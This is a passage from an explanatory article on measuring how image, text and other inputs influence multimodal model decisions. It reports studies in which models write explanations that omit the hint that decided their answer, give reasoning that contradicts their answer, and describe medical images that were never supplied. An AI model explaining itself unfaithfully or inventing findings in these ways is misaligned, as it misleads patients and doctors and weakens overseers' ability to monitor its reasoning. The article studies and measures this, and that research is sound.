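Swapping one patient's data for another's can also test a written explanation. Suppose that the clinic replaces its software with a vision-language model, which receives the X-ray, the laboratory value and the note, and writes a diagnosis with reasons. The model generates this text one token at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, given the inputs and the text so far, and the software picks one. The word "pneumonia" comes from this process, and so does the phrase "opacity in the right lower lung". No part of the system keeps track of which patches of the film made "pneumonia" likely. The explanation is a further output, and the inputs that made it likely need not be those that made the diagnosis likely. (The same goes for a citation that a model writes into its own answer.)

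*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) cites evidence that a model's explanation can rely on different inputs from its answer. Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank found in 2025 that images contributed significantly more to the explanations of vision-language models than to their answers. A model could therefore base its diagnosis mostly on a doctor's note and still accurately describe the haze on an X-ray.

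An engineer can test the clinic's explanation by replacing the X-ray with one showing clear lungs, keeping the other inputs the same, and generating the whole text again.

| | Explanation still describes an opacity | Explanation no longer describes one |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis is still pneumonia | No sign that the film affected either | The film affected the explanation but did not decide the diagnosis |
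| Diagnosis changes | The film mattered, but the explanation does not reflect what it shows | The explanation passes |

The replacement film should also come from City Hospital. Otherwise the missing hospital name could change the diagnosis, and the explanation would pass the test for the wrong reason. If the diagnosis stays the same, the original film may still have been sufficient on its own, because the laboratory value could have supported the same diagnosis without it.

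### Ten models predict their own answers

Javadov and colleagues ran a test of this kind on ten vision-language models, using problems with two inputs each. They showed a model one input and asked what its answer was, what it would answer if given both, and whether the one input was enough. They then supplied both inputs and compared the results.

| Task | Inputs | Predicted changes of answer (median) | Actual changes (median) |
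|---|---|---|---|
| Genres of a film | Plot summary and poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Maximum flow through a network | The same network as text and as a picture | 0% | 34.4% |
| Questions about a road scene | Two sets of three camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% |
| Parity of a mathematical function | The same function as text and as a picture | 0% | 7.4% |

The actual rate was higher than the predicted rate in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. In the other two, the missing input changed nothing. For the networks and functions, predicting no change was reasonable because both versions carry the same information, but the models didn't process the two versions equally well.

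Model warnings that the input was insufficient were usually correct. On the film task, the answer then changed in a median of 77.6% of cases. But these warnings covered only 13.9% of the answers that changed.

When the models had received both inputs, their reports also overstated how often one input alone would have given the same answer. On the film task, the reports implied that the plot summary alone would have given the same answer, and the poster alone would not, for 48.8% of films, but this was true for 25.5%. Neither input alone reproduced the answer for 38% of films, but the reports implied this for only 14.3%.

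The result was more favourable for the road scenes, where annotators had marked which camera view supports each answer. When the models' reports singled out one set of cameras, it was the annotated set in 97.3% of cases. When rerunning the model with each set singled one out, it was the annotated set in 86.9% of cases. A model's report may therefore be better at identifying which view supports the answer than which view influenced it, since the model can name the view that shows the answer even when its answer didn't depend on that view. Javadov and colleagues treat this as a small probe because it had only 55 questions.

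Some of the gap between predicted and actual changes comes from the method. Asking for a report changes some answers by itself, though the gap remained when the researchers used the same prompt on both sides. The prompt also included a remark that repeating an answer was expected if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed this remark for two models, predicted changes on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, still far below the actual rate. A more basic objection, which Parcalabescu and Frank made in 2024, is that tests on outputs alone measure whether a model is consistent with itself, not whether its explanation matches its internal computation. Javadov and colleagues accordingly claim only to measure behaviour.

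### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

A simpler test is to ask a model about an image without attaching it or saying that it is missing. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues gave this test to leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 200 questions, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows. A *mirage* is a response that describes the non-existent image without any sign of uncertainty. GPT-5 judged the responses, and those in which it found neither doubt nor a mention of the missing image were counted as mirages.

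On average, the models produced mirages in more than 60% of cases. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with appropriate anatomical details. Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly 98 people in a missing photograph of a crowd. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100%.

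Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching any images. In its invented findings, the model reported disease far more often than normal results, and serious conditions such as heart attack and melanoma were among the most common. The researchers falsely stated in the prompts that an image was attached, so they were also testing whether the model would reject a false premise. A clinic's software could easily send a prompt with the same false statement after a failed upload.

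### What the benchmarks measured

Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) about images and video, with and without the visual inputs. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and between 60% and 99% on individual benchmarks.

Lucky guesses inflate these percentages. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 75% with images would keep two thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random, which would score about 50%. But guessing doesn't explain all the accuracy that remains without images. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and about 44% without them, while random guessing would score 20%.

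The most extreme result came from a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters. Asadi and colleagues trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Training on the benchmark's own questions gave it an advantage, so its score mainly reflects patterns in how people and programs wrote the questions. The model also generated explanations that described the X-rays and were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. Because it cannot process images, these explanations show that a model can describe an X-ray convincingly without seeing it.

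Accuracy fell when the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. In MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of 30 academic subjects, the model did better without the warning in 23 subjects and worse in only five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the warning makes the model more cautious, so it no longer exploits hidden patterns in the questions, but they acknowledge that they did not identify the mechanism. Benchmark designers who ask a model to guess, to weed out questions it can answer without the image, will miss some of them.

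The researchers propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in three benchmarks. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images. That is worse than random guessing, so the drop from 61.5% is a poor estimate of how much the model had relied on text. The procedure deletes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck, as well as those whose text gives away the answer. Three independent random guessers would remove about half of a five-option benchmark. The procedure also keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer.

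*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a later test with science questions, found a larger loss of accuracy without images, but responses mentioned the missing images little more often. The 28 models answered 35.5% of 1,116 questions correctly with images and 21.0% without. Only 9.2% of the responses without images mentioned that a necessary image was missing.

### A single decision with the image present

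None of this proves that models ignore the images they receive, and Asadi and colleagues explicitly reject that conclusion. If accuracy rises from 44% to 61.5% when the images are included, the images must have changed some answers. But that increase, like the results of ablations on whole test sets, doesn't show whether the images changed the answer for the woman at the clinic. A description of her lungs doesn't show this either, because a model can produce one without receiving an X-ray.

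In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages inside two models while the image was present. They labelled a response given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar wording without the image, and as genuine if the model reported that it could not answer without the image. They then trained small classifiers to predict these labels from the models' internal values. When the two classes contained near-identical questions about the same images, simple classifiers were right in 61% to 72% of cases across three benchmarks. A classifier that received only the words of the responses was right in 52% to 65%.

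Another set of classifiers reached 77% to 92% by using the difference between internal values with and without the image. The labels also came from comparing those two runs, which makes the result less impressive. The labels are also uncertain, because a model that uses the image to identify a clear fracture may give the same answer it would have guessed without it, and its response would then count as mirage-like.

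Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from patterns in the text and one in which it forms something like an internal picture of an image that isn't there. If so, removing textual clues from benchmarks would reduce only the first kind. The evidence is indirect, mainly that the classifiers worked better on one radiology benchmark than on the others.

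### Catching mirages and training them away

If a model's own text doesn't reveal that an image is missing, another program can check the input. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) use a separate image network in *Detect Before You Leap* to measure how well parts of the image match the words of the question, and how that match changes from the early layers to the late ones. A relevant image should match better in the late layers. They tested the method with 14 vision-language models on questions paired with the correct image, an unrelated image of the same type, an image of another type, or a black image.

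The mirage rate here is the share of all test items that have an unsuitable image and still receive an answer. Since three of the four pairings are unsuitable, a model that answers everything scores 75%. Without the detector, the models' rates ranged from 57.3% to 75.0%. The image check alone reduced the rate to 7.5%, which means it still let through about one in ten unsuitable images. Adding further signals, including the model's own assessment of the image, lowered the rate to between 5.9% and 7.2%.

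Other researchers try to teach models to decline to answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that leading models rarely declined under ordinary prompts. They declined when an image or text was missing, but tried to make sense of degraded or contradictory evidence. The paper recommends training models to decline rather than relying on better prompts or additional agents.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training permits mirages. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the correct answer. Training minimises a loss that measures how surprising the correct answers are to the model. The lowest average loss possible is *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*), the uncertainty that remains about the answer given the question and the image. A model that ignores the image can reach *H*(*A* | *Q*). The penalty for ignoring it is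 the difference:

*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*),

which is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose that 90% of the training films that come with the question "Is there pneumonia?" do show pneumonia. Ignoring the films then costs at most 0.47 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if half of them do. Training also contains no missing or mismatched images, so nothing in the loss rewards a model for declining.

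Ahmed and colleagues change both things. They first train the part of the model that passes image information to the language network to match each question with the correct image rather than wrong ones. They then show the model each question with its correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same type and a wrong image of another type, and train it to decline in the last three cases. The mirage rate, here the share of unsuitable images that lead to a mirage, fell in all 15 training runs across ten models. It had ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% and ended between 2.9% and 18.1%. (The automatic judge flagged too many mirages compared with human annotators, so the true rates are probably lower.)

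The training must include unsuitable images. In smaller experiments on one model, further training on correct images alone raised the mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images left the rate at 77.3%.

Across four training runs of the same model, the method cut the average mirage rate from 73.9% to 0.4% for black images, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% for wrong images of the same type, which in a hospital would be another patient's chest X-ray. The model also declined to answer for 14.8% of correct images, up from 2.6%. In a second model, one run cut mirages to 2.9%, but the model declined to answer for 44.3% of correct images.

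Both approaches aim to ensure that the image suits the question, but neither establishes what an answer relied on. The film from City Hospital suits the question, yet a model could still take its answer from the name in the corner.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Hint experiments study cues like the hospital name. Researchers add a clue to the question, confirm that it changes the answer, and check whether the model mentions it in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it generates before its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues found that a suggested answer could change a model's choice without appearing in its reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues found in 2025 that this also happened with reasoning models, which are specially trained to work through problems in writing.

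Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, extended the method to images. They used 100 questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, with a coloured box around each object. Clues in the text included a remark giving the supposed answer, asterisks around one option, and the order of the options. Clues in the image included a written hint, a thicker box, and the left-right position of the objects. Each question came in two versions, one where the clue pointed to the right answer and one where it pointed to the wrong answer.

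The analysis covered only clues that had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The rate at which models mentioned a clue was based only on questions that a model got right with the helpful version of the clue and wrong with the misleading one. GPT-4.1 then classified the written reasoning as relying on the clue, mentioning but dismissing it, or leaving it out.

Ordinary models and models that had learned to reason by imitating written examples almost never acknowledged relying on a clue. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching correct answers, did so much more often, though less often for clues in images than for clues in text. They were also more likely to mention a clue when it pointed to the wrong answer. The comparison is less reliable because the makers of some of those models do not release the full reasoning. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the researchers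 had a detailed summary. For Google's Gemini models, they used reasoning that they had prompted the models to include in their answers.

Some of the reasoning contradicted the answer. In one case, the reasoning correctly placed a door closer than a refrigerator, but the answer given was the refrigerator. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest treating such contradictions as a warning that a hidden clue may have influenced the answer.

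In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models geometry and other mathematical problems that appeared entirely within an image, and added text suggesting a wrong answer. The suggestions influenced the models even when the image contained enough evidence to solve the problem. Reasoning models mentioned the suggestion more often than ordinary models did, but their long, fluent explanations could also appear to work from the diagram while following the text. Contradictions with the image were easier to spot in the ordinary models' shorter explanations.

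### When written reasoning does carry evidence

A chain of thought can omit the decisive clue and still contribute to the answer, because each token written before the answer becomes an input to the next step. On a problem with several stages, the model can write down intermediate results and then use them. Reasoning that it writes after its answer comes too late to affect that answer.

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested how much the written steps matter by cutting the reasoning short at different points and asking for an answer. The effect depended on both the model and the task. On mathematical problems with diagrams, reasoning models became steadily more accurate as they kept more of their reasoning, while ordinary models changed little. On easier science questions, most models were already accurate with little or no reasoning, and more of it hardly helped. The models also tended to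 settle on an answer early and then reinforce it, even when it was wrong.

Evidence from an image can reach the answer through the model's written reasoning. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture in which an officer's cap is an important clue. Scored only by its direct effect on the answer, the relevant part of the image ranked 164th out of 176. Following the single strongest route through the written reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all the routes, including those through the words "wearing" and "badge", raised it to 2nd. These scores are estimates from inside the network, but across six benchmarks the paper's method predicted the effect of removing and restoring inputs better on average than earlier methods. A method that ignores the written reasoning can therefore greatly underestimate the influence of an image whose content the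 model has already put into words.

Javadov and colleagues also cite Mayne and colleagues (2026), who found that a model's explanations help predict its answers to related questions. This is compatible with the hint experiments, because an explanation may describe a model's usual approach well and still omit the clue that decided a particular case.

Suppose the clinic's model writes "haze on the right, the same side as the crackles" before it gives its diagnosis. An engineer can change "right" to "left", let the model continue, and see whether the diagnosis changes. She can also move the haze to the left on the film and see whether the model writes a different sentence. If both changes have the expected effect, that is good evidence that the film influenced the diagnosis through the written reason. Balasubramanian and colleagues are wary of editing a model's reasoning, because the edited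 text may be unlike anything the model would write. They also point out that the same hidden factor can shape both the reasoning and the answer. If editing the sentence doesn't change the diagnosis, the film may still have affected it through the network's internal values rather than through the sentence.

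## Measuring how much each modality contributed

Engineers can measure a source's influence by experimenting on the inputs, without relying on anything the model writes. They have to decide what to put in place of the removed source, which combinations of sources to test, and whether to compare single predictions or accuracy. Each decision can change the measured contribution from large to small.

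### Leave-one-out ablation

Let *N* be the set of all sources, and let *v*(*S*) be the result when the system receives the sources in *S* intact and replacements for all the others. The result can be the probability for one patient or the accuracy on a whole test set. The leave-one-out score of source *i* is

LOO<sub>i</sub> = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*).

Suppose a repaired version of the clinic's software gives the woman a probability of 0.88, which falls to 0.60 without the film, 0.70 without the laboratory value and 0.86 without the note. The scores, which are the drops in probability, are 0.28, 0.18 and 0.02. Their sum, 0.48, has no meaning of its own, so the percentages from dividing each score by it would not be shares of any meaningful quantity.

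Wei and colleagues estimate built-in dependence by comparing logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities, and adding up the absolute changes over all classes. This does not require knowing the correct answer, so it works on a single case.

Xu, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution-Guided Asymmetric Learning for Robust Multimodal Fusion under Imbalance and Noise*, instead train a separate model without each modality and compare the log-probabilities that the models give to the correct answers. A model trained without a modality can compensate, for example by learning to get more out of the laboratory value when it has no film. The comparison therefore measures how useful films are for the task, which may differ greatly from how much the original model relies on them.

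### Shuffling a modality across cases

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, replace the image in each case with one from a randomly chosen case, and keep the question and the correct answer. Their score for modality *m* is

*P*<sub>m</sub> = [accuracy with all inputs − average accuracy with *m* shuffled] / *Z*.

The divisor *Z* can be the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, which helps compare easy tasks with hard ones. It can also be the model's own accuracy, which helps compare strong models with weak ones.

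LXMERT, a vision-language model from 2019, correctly answered 69.0% of a standard set of questions about photographs. Its accuracy fell to 36.5% with shuffled images and to 27.4% with shuffled questions. Always giving the most common answer scored 31.4%. Dividing each drop in accuracy by *Z*, here the 68.6 points between that baseline and 100%, gives a score of 47% for the image and 61% for the question. The scores add up to more than 100% because many answers depend on both.

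A low score can also help researchers find a shortcut. VQA-CP, a collection of questions about images, has different answer frequencies in training and testing so that models can't succeed by memorising common answers. CSS, the most accurate model that Gat and colleagues tested on it, got 83.1% of the yes-or-no questions right, and 82.5% with shuffled images. CSS generates extra training examples by masking important objects or words, and these examples had evened out the frequencies of "yes" and "no". When Gat and colleagues trained an older model on samples from CSS without altering the images or questions, its overall accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, almost matching CSS's 57.9%.

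The score for the video was also low in a dataset of questions about social situations in videos. Gat and colleagues noticed that correct answers tended to sound positive and incorrect ones negative. Using only the answers, an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier with no training on the task got 66.7% right. The published model, which also received the video and the question, got 64.8%.

*SHAPE* (2022) points out a weakness in this score. Some borrowed images come from cases with the same correct answer and others from cases with a different one. The two kinds of swap push accuracy in opposite directions, so their effects can cancel out.

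### Shapley values over modalities

Removing one source at a time leaves open what happens when several are missing. The Shapley value covers every combination. For two sources, it averages what the first adds to nothing and what it adds to the second:

φ<sub>1</sub> = ½ [*v*({1}) − *v*(∅)] + ½ [*v*({1, 2}) − *v*({2})].

For *n* sources, the formula is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

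where the sum covers all sets *S* that leave out *i*. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The values always add up to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅), the difference between the result with every source and the result with none.

An exact calculation needs 2<sup>n</sup> results, which means eight for text, sound and video. The number becomes unmanageable when every word and every patch of an image counts as a source. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, therefore estimate the values from a random sample:

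1. They replace random sets of words with a placeholder and random sets of image patches with black, and record the model's output each time. The output might be the probability that a caption matches an image.
2. From these outputs they estimate a Shapley value φ<sub>j</sub> for each text token and each patch. With *p* tokens and patches in total, they sample 2*p* + 1 of the 2<sup>p</sup> possible sets.
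3. They add up the absolute values in each modality, Φ<sub>T</sub> = Σ|φ<sub>j</sub>| for text and Φ<sub>I</sub> = Σ|φ<sub>j</sub>| for the image. The text share is Φ<sub>T</sub> / (Φ<sub>T</sub> + Φ<sub>I</sub>), and the image has the rest.

Because the last step uses absolute values, a modality can have a large share even when its contributions cancel out. If two words have values of +0.3 and −0.3, and a single patch has +0.2, the text share is 75%, although the patch accounts for the whole net change. This is reasonable for Parcalabescu and Frank's purpose, which is to measure how active each modality is, regardless of direction, but it would mislead a doctor who wanted to know which modality tipped the decision. Random estimation errors also accumulate instead of cancelling, which can favour a modality with many tokens. Parcalabescu and Frank limit this by keeping the numbers of text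 tokens and patches similar.

Tests of six models with MM-SHAP found that CLIP used both modalities about equally, LXMERT leaned towards the image, and four versions of ALBEF leaned towards the text. Earlier researchers had disagreed about which modality such models generally favour. Gat and colleagues found that text mattered more, while Stella Frank and colleagues, who removed parts of the inputs, found in 2021 that images did. Both teams had tested LXMERT. It leans towards text by the perceptual score and towards images by MM-SHAP, so any claim about which modality it relies on needs to specify the measurement and the task.

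### Two sources, three systems

A small table of three hypothetical systems shows what these scores can hide. Each system receives two sources and either raises a flag (1) or doesn't (0). None raises the flag when both sources are missing.

| What the flag needs | First source alone | Second source alone | Both | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either source | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
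| Both sources | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Only the first source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

If either source alone is enough to raise the flag, removing one changes nothing. An engineer who blanks the film, restores it and then blanks the laboratory value would measure no influence from either, even though the flag depends entirely on the two of them. If the flag requires both sources, removing either one clears it, so each gets full credit and the scores add up to 2.

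The first source also has a leave-one-out score of 1 in both the second and third rows. Amit and colleagues make this criticism of accuracy drops in general, since a drop cannot show whether a modality is informative by itself or only in combination with another.

Shapley values always add up to 1 in this table, which makes them look more trustworthy, but they are the same for the first two systems. Each source gets ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½ when either source suffices, and ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½ when the flag needs both. A hospital that wants to drop the blood test to save money needs to know which system it has, because the flag would remain in the first but disappear in the second.

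With two sources, reporting what each achieves alone, next to its leave-one-out score, removes the ambiguity. The pair of numbers for each source is 1 and 0 in the first system, and 0 and 1 in the second. The Shapley value is simply their average, so publishing only the average discards the useful part. (Redundancy and synergy, as quantities of information, are another way to express the difference.)

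### Does the model need to combine its inputs?

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, test whether a model gains anything from reading an image and a text together. Their method, EMAP, runs the model on every text paired with every image in a test set, including pairs that don't belong together. For text *t*<sub>i</sub> and image *v*<sub>i</sub>, it replaces the model's score *f*(*t*<sub>i</sub>, *v*<sub>i</sub>) with

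(1/*N*) Σ<sub>j</sub> *f*(*t*<sub>i</sub>, *v*<sub>j</sub>) + (1/*N*) Σ<sub>j</sub> *f*(*t*<sub>j</sub>, *v*<sub>i</sub>) − (1/*N*²) Σ<sub>j,k</sub> *f*(*t*<sub>j</sub>, *v*<sub>k</sub>),

where *N* is now the number of cases. The first term is the text's average score with all the images, the second is the image's average score with all the texts, and the third is the overall average. Hessel and Lee prove that no other sum of a text score and an image score comes closer to the model, measured by squared error over all the pairs. If accuracy stays the same after the replacement, the model didn't need interaction to get its answers right. The cost is *N*² runs, or 250,000 for a test set of 500 cases.

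Suppose a model scores a patient 1 if the haze on the film is on the same side as the crackles in the note, and 0 otherwise. If left and right are equally common in both films and notes, the average score is ½ for each film across all notes, for each note across all films, and overall. EMAP then gives every patient ½ + ½ − ½ = ½, so the score no longer shows whether the sides match.

The result is different for a model that gives a score of 1 only if the film shows haze and the note mentions crackles. If all four combinations of the two signs are equally common, EMAP gives ¾ to patients with both signs, ¼ to patients with one and −¼ to patients with neither. A cutoff of ½ still classifies everyone correctly. A model can therefore need both sources, as in the second row of the table, and lose no accuracy under EMAP. Of the 16 possible yes-or-no rules for two yes-or-no inputs, only "exactly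 one of them" and "both or neither" cannot be reproduced by adding a separate score for each input and applying a cutoff.

Hessel and Lee first checked the method on tasks that require interaction. On artificial data, it reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to guessing. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on the collection of photograph questions that Gat and colleagues used, and from 60.3% to 41.0% on another collection.

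They then tried seven tasks based on social media posts, such as judging the mood of a tweet with a picture. On six of them, the best model's EMAP version scored almost as well as the model itself and gave the same answer in more than 95% of cases. On one sentiment task, a complex model had beaten a simple linear one by 80.9% to 76.1%. Its EMAP version still scored 80.7%, so little of that lead came from relating text to image. These results apply to models from 2020 and particular datasets. Hessel and Lee allow that the tasks may reward interaction and that the models may have had too little data to learn it.

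### What to put in place of a missing source

Every formula above depends on the replacement, and no choice is neutral. For example, if the engineer enters zero for the laboratory value, the system interprets it as a lack of inflammation, which is evidence against pneumonia, rather than as a missing result.

Suppose the final component adds one point to its score for every 100 milligrams per litre of C-reactive protein. The woman's value of 240 contributes 2.4 points compared with zero, 1.6 compared with the clinic's average of, say, 80, and nothing compared with another patient who also has 240. Comparing her value with every patient's and averaging the differences also gives 1.6, but only because the component is linear. If it instead adds one point whenever the value exceeds 200, and one patient in ten exceeds that, her value contributes 1 point compared with the clinic's average and 0.9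 when the differences are averaged over all patients.

Engineers who fill gaps in data with zeros may be filling them with averages without noticing, because they often rescale features so that the training average becomes zero. In a video, this amounts to showing the network an average face, as Kong, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness*. Their network instead fills gaps with a learned value and tracks which moments are missing.

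A blank image has the opposite problem, since it may be unlike anything in the training data. If so, the network's response to a completely black film reflects the blackness as much as the missing film. Amit and colleagues criticise MM-SHAP for being sensitive to this kind of masking. Random noise is just as unusual, and it can itself become a cue if it occurs more often with some answers than with others, as it probably did with the handwritten digits in Tenali and colleagues' experiments.

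The stage at which the engineer removes the source also affects the result. A text encoder mixes neighbouring words, so blanking a word's features after encoding leaves traces of it in the features of the words around it. Kong and colleagues removed stretches of text, sound or video from clips of people speaking and predicted the speakers' sentiment. Their system's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, was 0.639 when they masked the text after encoding and 0.607 when they deleted the same words beforehand. Masking after encoding can therefore make text look less important than it is.

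Borrowed films are at least real films, but the result depends on which hospital they come from. If the engineer borrows only from other City Hospital patients, the hospital's name stays in the corner of the film, the image score barely moves, and the film appears to have no influence. If she borrows from other hospitals, the score drops sharply. The disagreement is more useful here than either result because it points to something City Hospital's films have in common.

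### A drop in accuracy and a changed prediction

If shuffling the films of 100 patients changes 20 of the clinic's flags, turning ten correct decisions into errors and ten errors into correct decisions, accuracy stays the same even though the films influenced the decisions for at least 20 people. The *flip rate*, the share of cases in which the system's choice changes, is 20%.

Parcalabescu and Frank describe two further ways in which accuracy can fail to show a modality's influence. First, if a model misreads an image and answers wrongly, and also answers wrongly without the image, the difference in accuracy is 0 − 0 = 0, even though the image caused the error. Second, a model that judges whether captions match pictures may properly compare a photograph of a dog with a caption about a cat and answer "no match". "No match" is still the right answer when the photograph is removed, so the photograph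 seems to have contributed nothing.

For these reasons, Parcalabescu and Frank measure changes in the model's output instead. But a change in probability from 0.95 to 0.85 wouldn't affect the woman's care if the clinic raises a flag at 0.5. Her doctor needs to know whether the flag would disappear without the film. The drop in accuracy over many patients would be more useful to someone deciding whether to buy an X-ray machine.

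### Why training favours the easier modality

In 2020, Weiyao Wang, Du Tran and Matt Feiszli linked the poor results of some multimodal networks to differences in how fast they learn from each modality during joint training. Yu Huang and colleagues called the problem *modality competition* in 2022.

A modality that is easy to learn can slow the learning of another by reducing the error that the other would have learned from. For example, a small network might score the correct one of two answers as *s* = *a* + *b*, where *a* comes from a sound branch and *b* from an image branch, and convert *s* into a probability *p*. With the usual training loss, the correction that flows back into each branch is proportional to 1 − *p*, which starts at 0.5. If sound is easier to learn and soon raises *p* to 0.95, 1 − *p* falls to 0.05 for both branches, however little the image branch has learned.

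Xiaokang Peng and colleagues proposed in 2022 to slow the learning of whichever modality is ahead. Xu and colleagues object that some modalities carry more information about the task than others, so holding back the best one can lead to a worse solution. They instead strengthen the updates of modalities that contribute a lot or still have room to improve, and report better accuracy than earlier methods on three sets of sound and video clips. This result supports their training method, but a more accurate network may still rely heavily on one modality. Wei and colleagues make a related criticism of the whole approach, arguing that balancing the training doesn't correct a network's dependence on one modality when it is in use.

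Gat and colleagues saw a similar pattern in models that answer questions or hold conversations about images. In 2021, the more accurate of these models tended to rely less on the image than their predecessors had.

### Reading attention from the brain

In *MERIT*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) measured this effect in a system for future hearing aids. Sixteen listeners sat among loudspeakers while four people spoke at once, and each listener attended to one of them. The system had to identify that talker from the audio and an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. It could also use gaze, head motion, motion in a video of the scene, and image features of whatever the listener was looking at. These additional inputs help because people usually look at the person they are listening to. They fail when the listener looks elsewhere, such as when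 a driver listens to a passenger while watching the road, and a hearing aid would then need the brain signal.

Before measuring how much each stream contributed, Alavi and Williamson tested a simple classifier that received only the four voices. It picked the attended one 55.8% of the time, where chance is 25%, probably because a loudness adjustment had cut off the peaks of the attended voice. An existing model reached 49.9% on these recordings, but its choices never changed when they shuffled the EEG. They then gave all four voices the same distribution of values, which lowered the audio-only classifier's accuracy to 26.0%.

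Each stream's credit is its exact Shapley value, calculated by shuffling each of the 32 possible combinations of streams across test cases. The credits are in percentage points and add up to the model's accuracy gain over the same model with every stream shuffled.

| | EEG only | All five streams |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy with every stream shuffled | 29.4% | 27.3% |
| Total credit | 39.7 | 54.4 |
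| Credit for EEG | 39.7 | 22.2 |
| Credit for what the listener looked at | – | 28.7 |
| Credit for gaze, head and scene motion | – | 3.6 |

Adding streams raised accuracy by more than 12 points, but the credit for the brain signal fell from 0.40 to 0.22 on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1. An earlier benchmark shuffled all the streams together, a method that would have shown only the rise in total credit here.

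Alavi and Williamson conclude that the extra streams let the model rely less on the EEG. The credits don't fully establish this, because the EEG's credit would fall even if the model made equally good use of it. In the two-source table, a source that suffices on its own has a Shapley value of 1 when it is the only source, and ½ once a second sufficient source is added. They also caution that the Shapley value splits shared credit this way.

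Another of their experiments allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. With decisions based on ten seconds of recording, separately trained models scored 19.1 points with the EEG alone, 40.1 with the other four streams and 45.0 with all five. Treating the other four as one source, the Shapley value of the EEG across these models is ½ [19.1 + (45.0 − 40.1)] = 12.0 points. In single models trained on all five streams in the ordinary way, the EEG's share was between 10.4 and 12.1 points. Overlap between the streams, rather than neglect of the EEG, could therefore explain most of the fall in that setting. The comparison is loose because it combines different models and merges four streams into one.

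A better test is to shuffle every stream except the EEG in the five-stream model, which is one of the 32 combinations. This is also closer to the practical problem, because shuffled gaze resembles a listener who looks at one person and listens to another. If accuracy fell far below 69.2%, the five-stream model would be a poor choice for such a listener, whether it had learned less from the EEG or given more weight to the misleading gaze.

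For very short recordings, the headline accuracy is clearly weak evidence about the brain. With two seconds of recording, the five-stream model reached 72.9%, but a model with only the EEG scored 2.6 points, while one with only the image features scored 45.7. Alavi and Williamson also tried to raise the EEG's credit by penalizing the model during training for not using a stream, but this didn't work. Selecting the saved version of the model by its credits instead of its accuracy raised the EEG's credit slightly, from 10.4 to 11.8 points in the ten-second setting.

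The information credited to an EEG recording may not come from the brain. The brain can respond to a sound only after it occurs, so Alavi and Williamson compared models given only EEG from after the sound with models given only EEG from before it. In a test where all the candidate voices belonged to the attended talker, the EEG from after the sound was credited with 29.6 points and the EEG from before it with 14.8. On two older public datasets, the two results differed by less than half a point. Listeners there wore earphones close to the electrodes, and Alavi and Williamson suspect that the sound leaked electrically into the recording, though they haven't shown it. A modality score would credit such a leak to the EEG, just as it would credit the hospital's name to the X-ray.

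## Separating shared, unique and joint information

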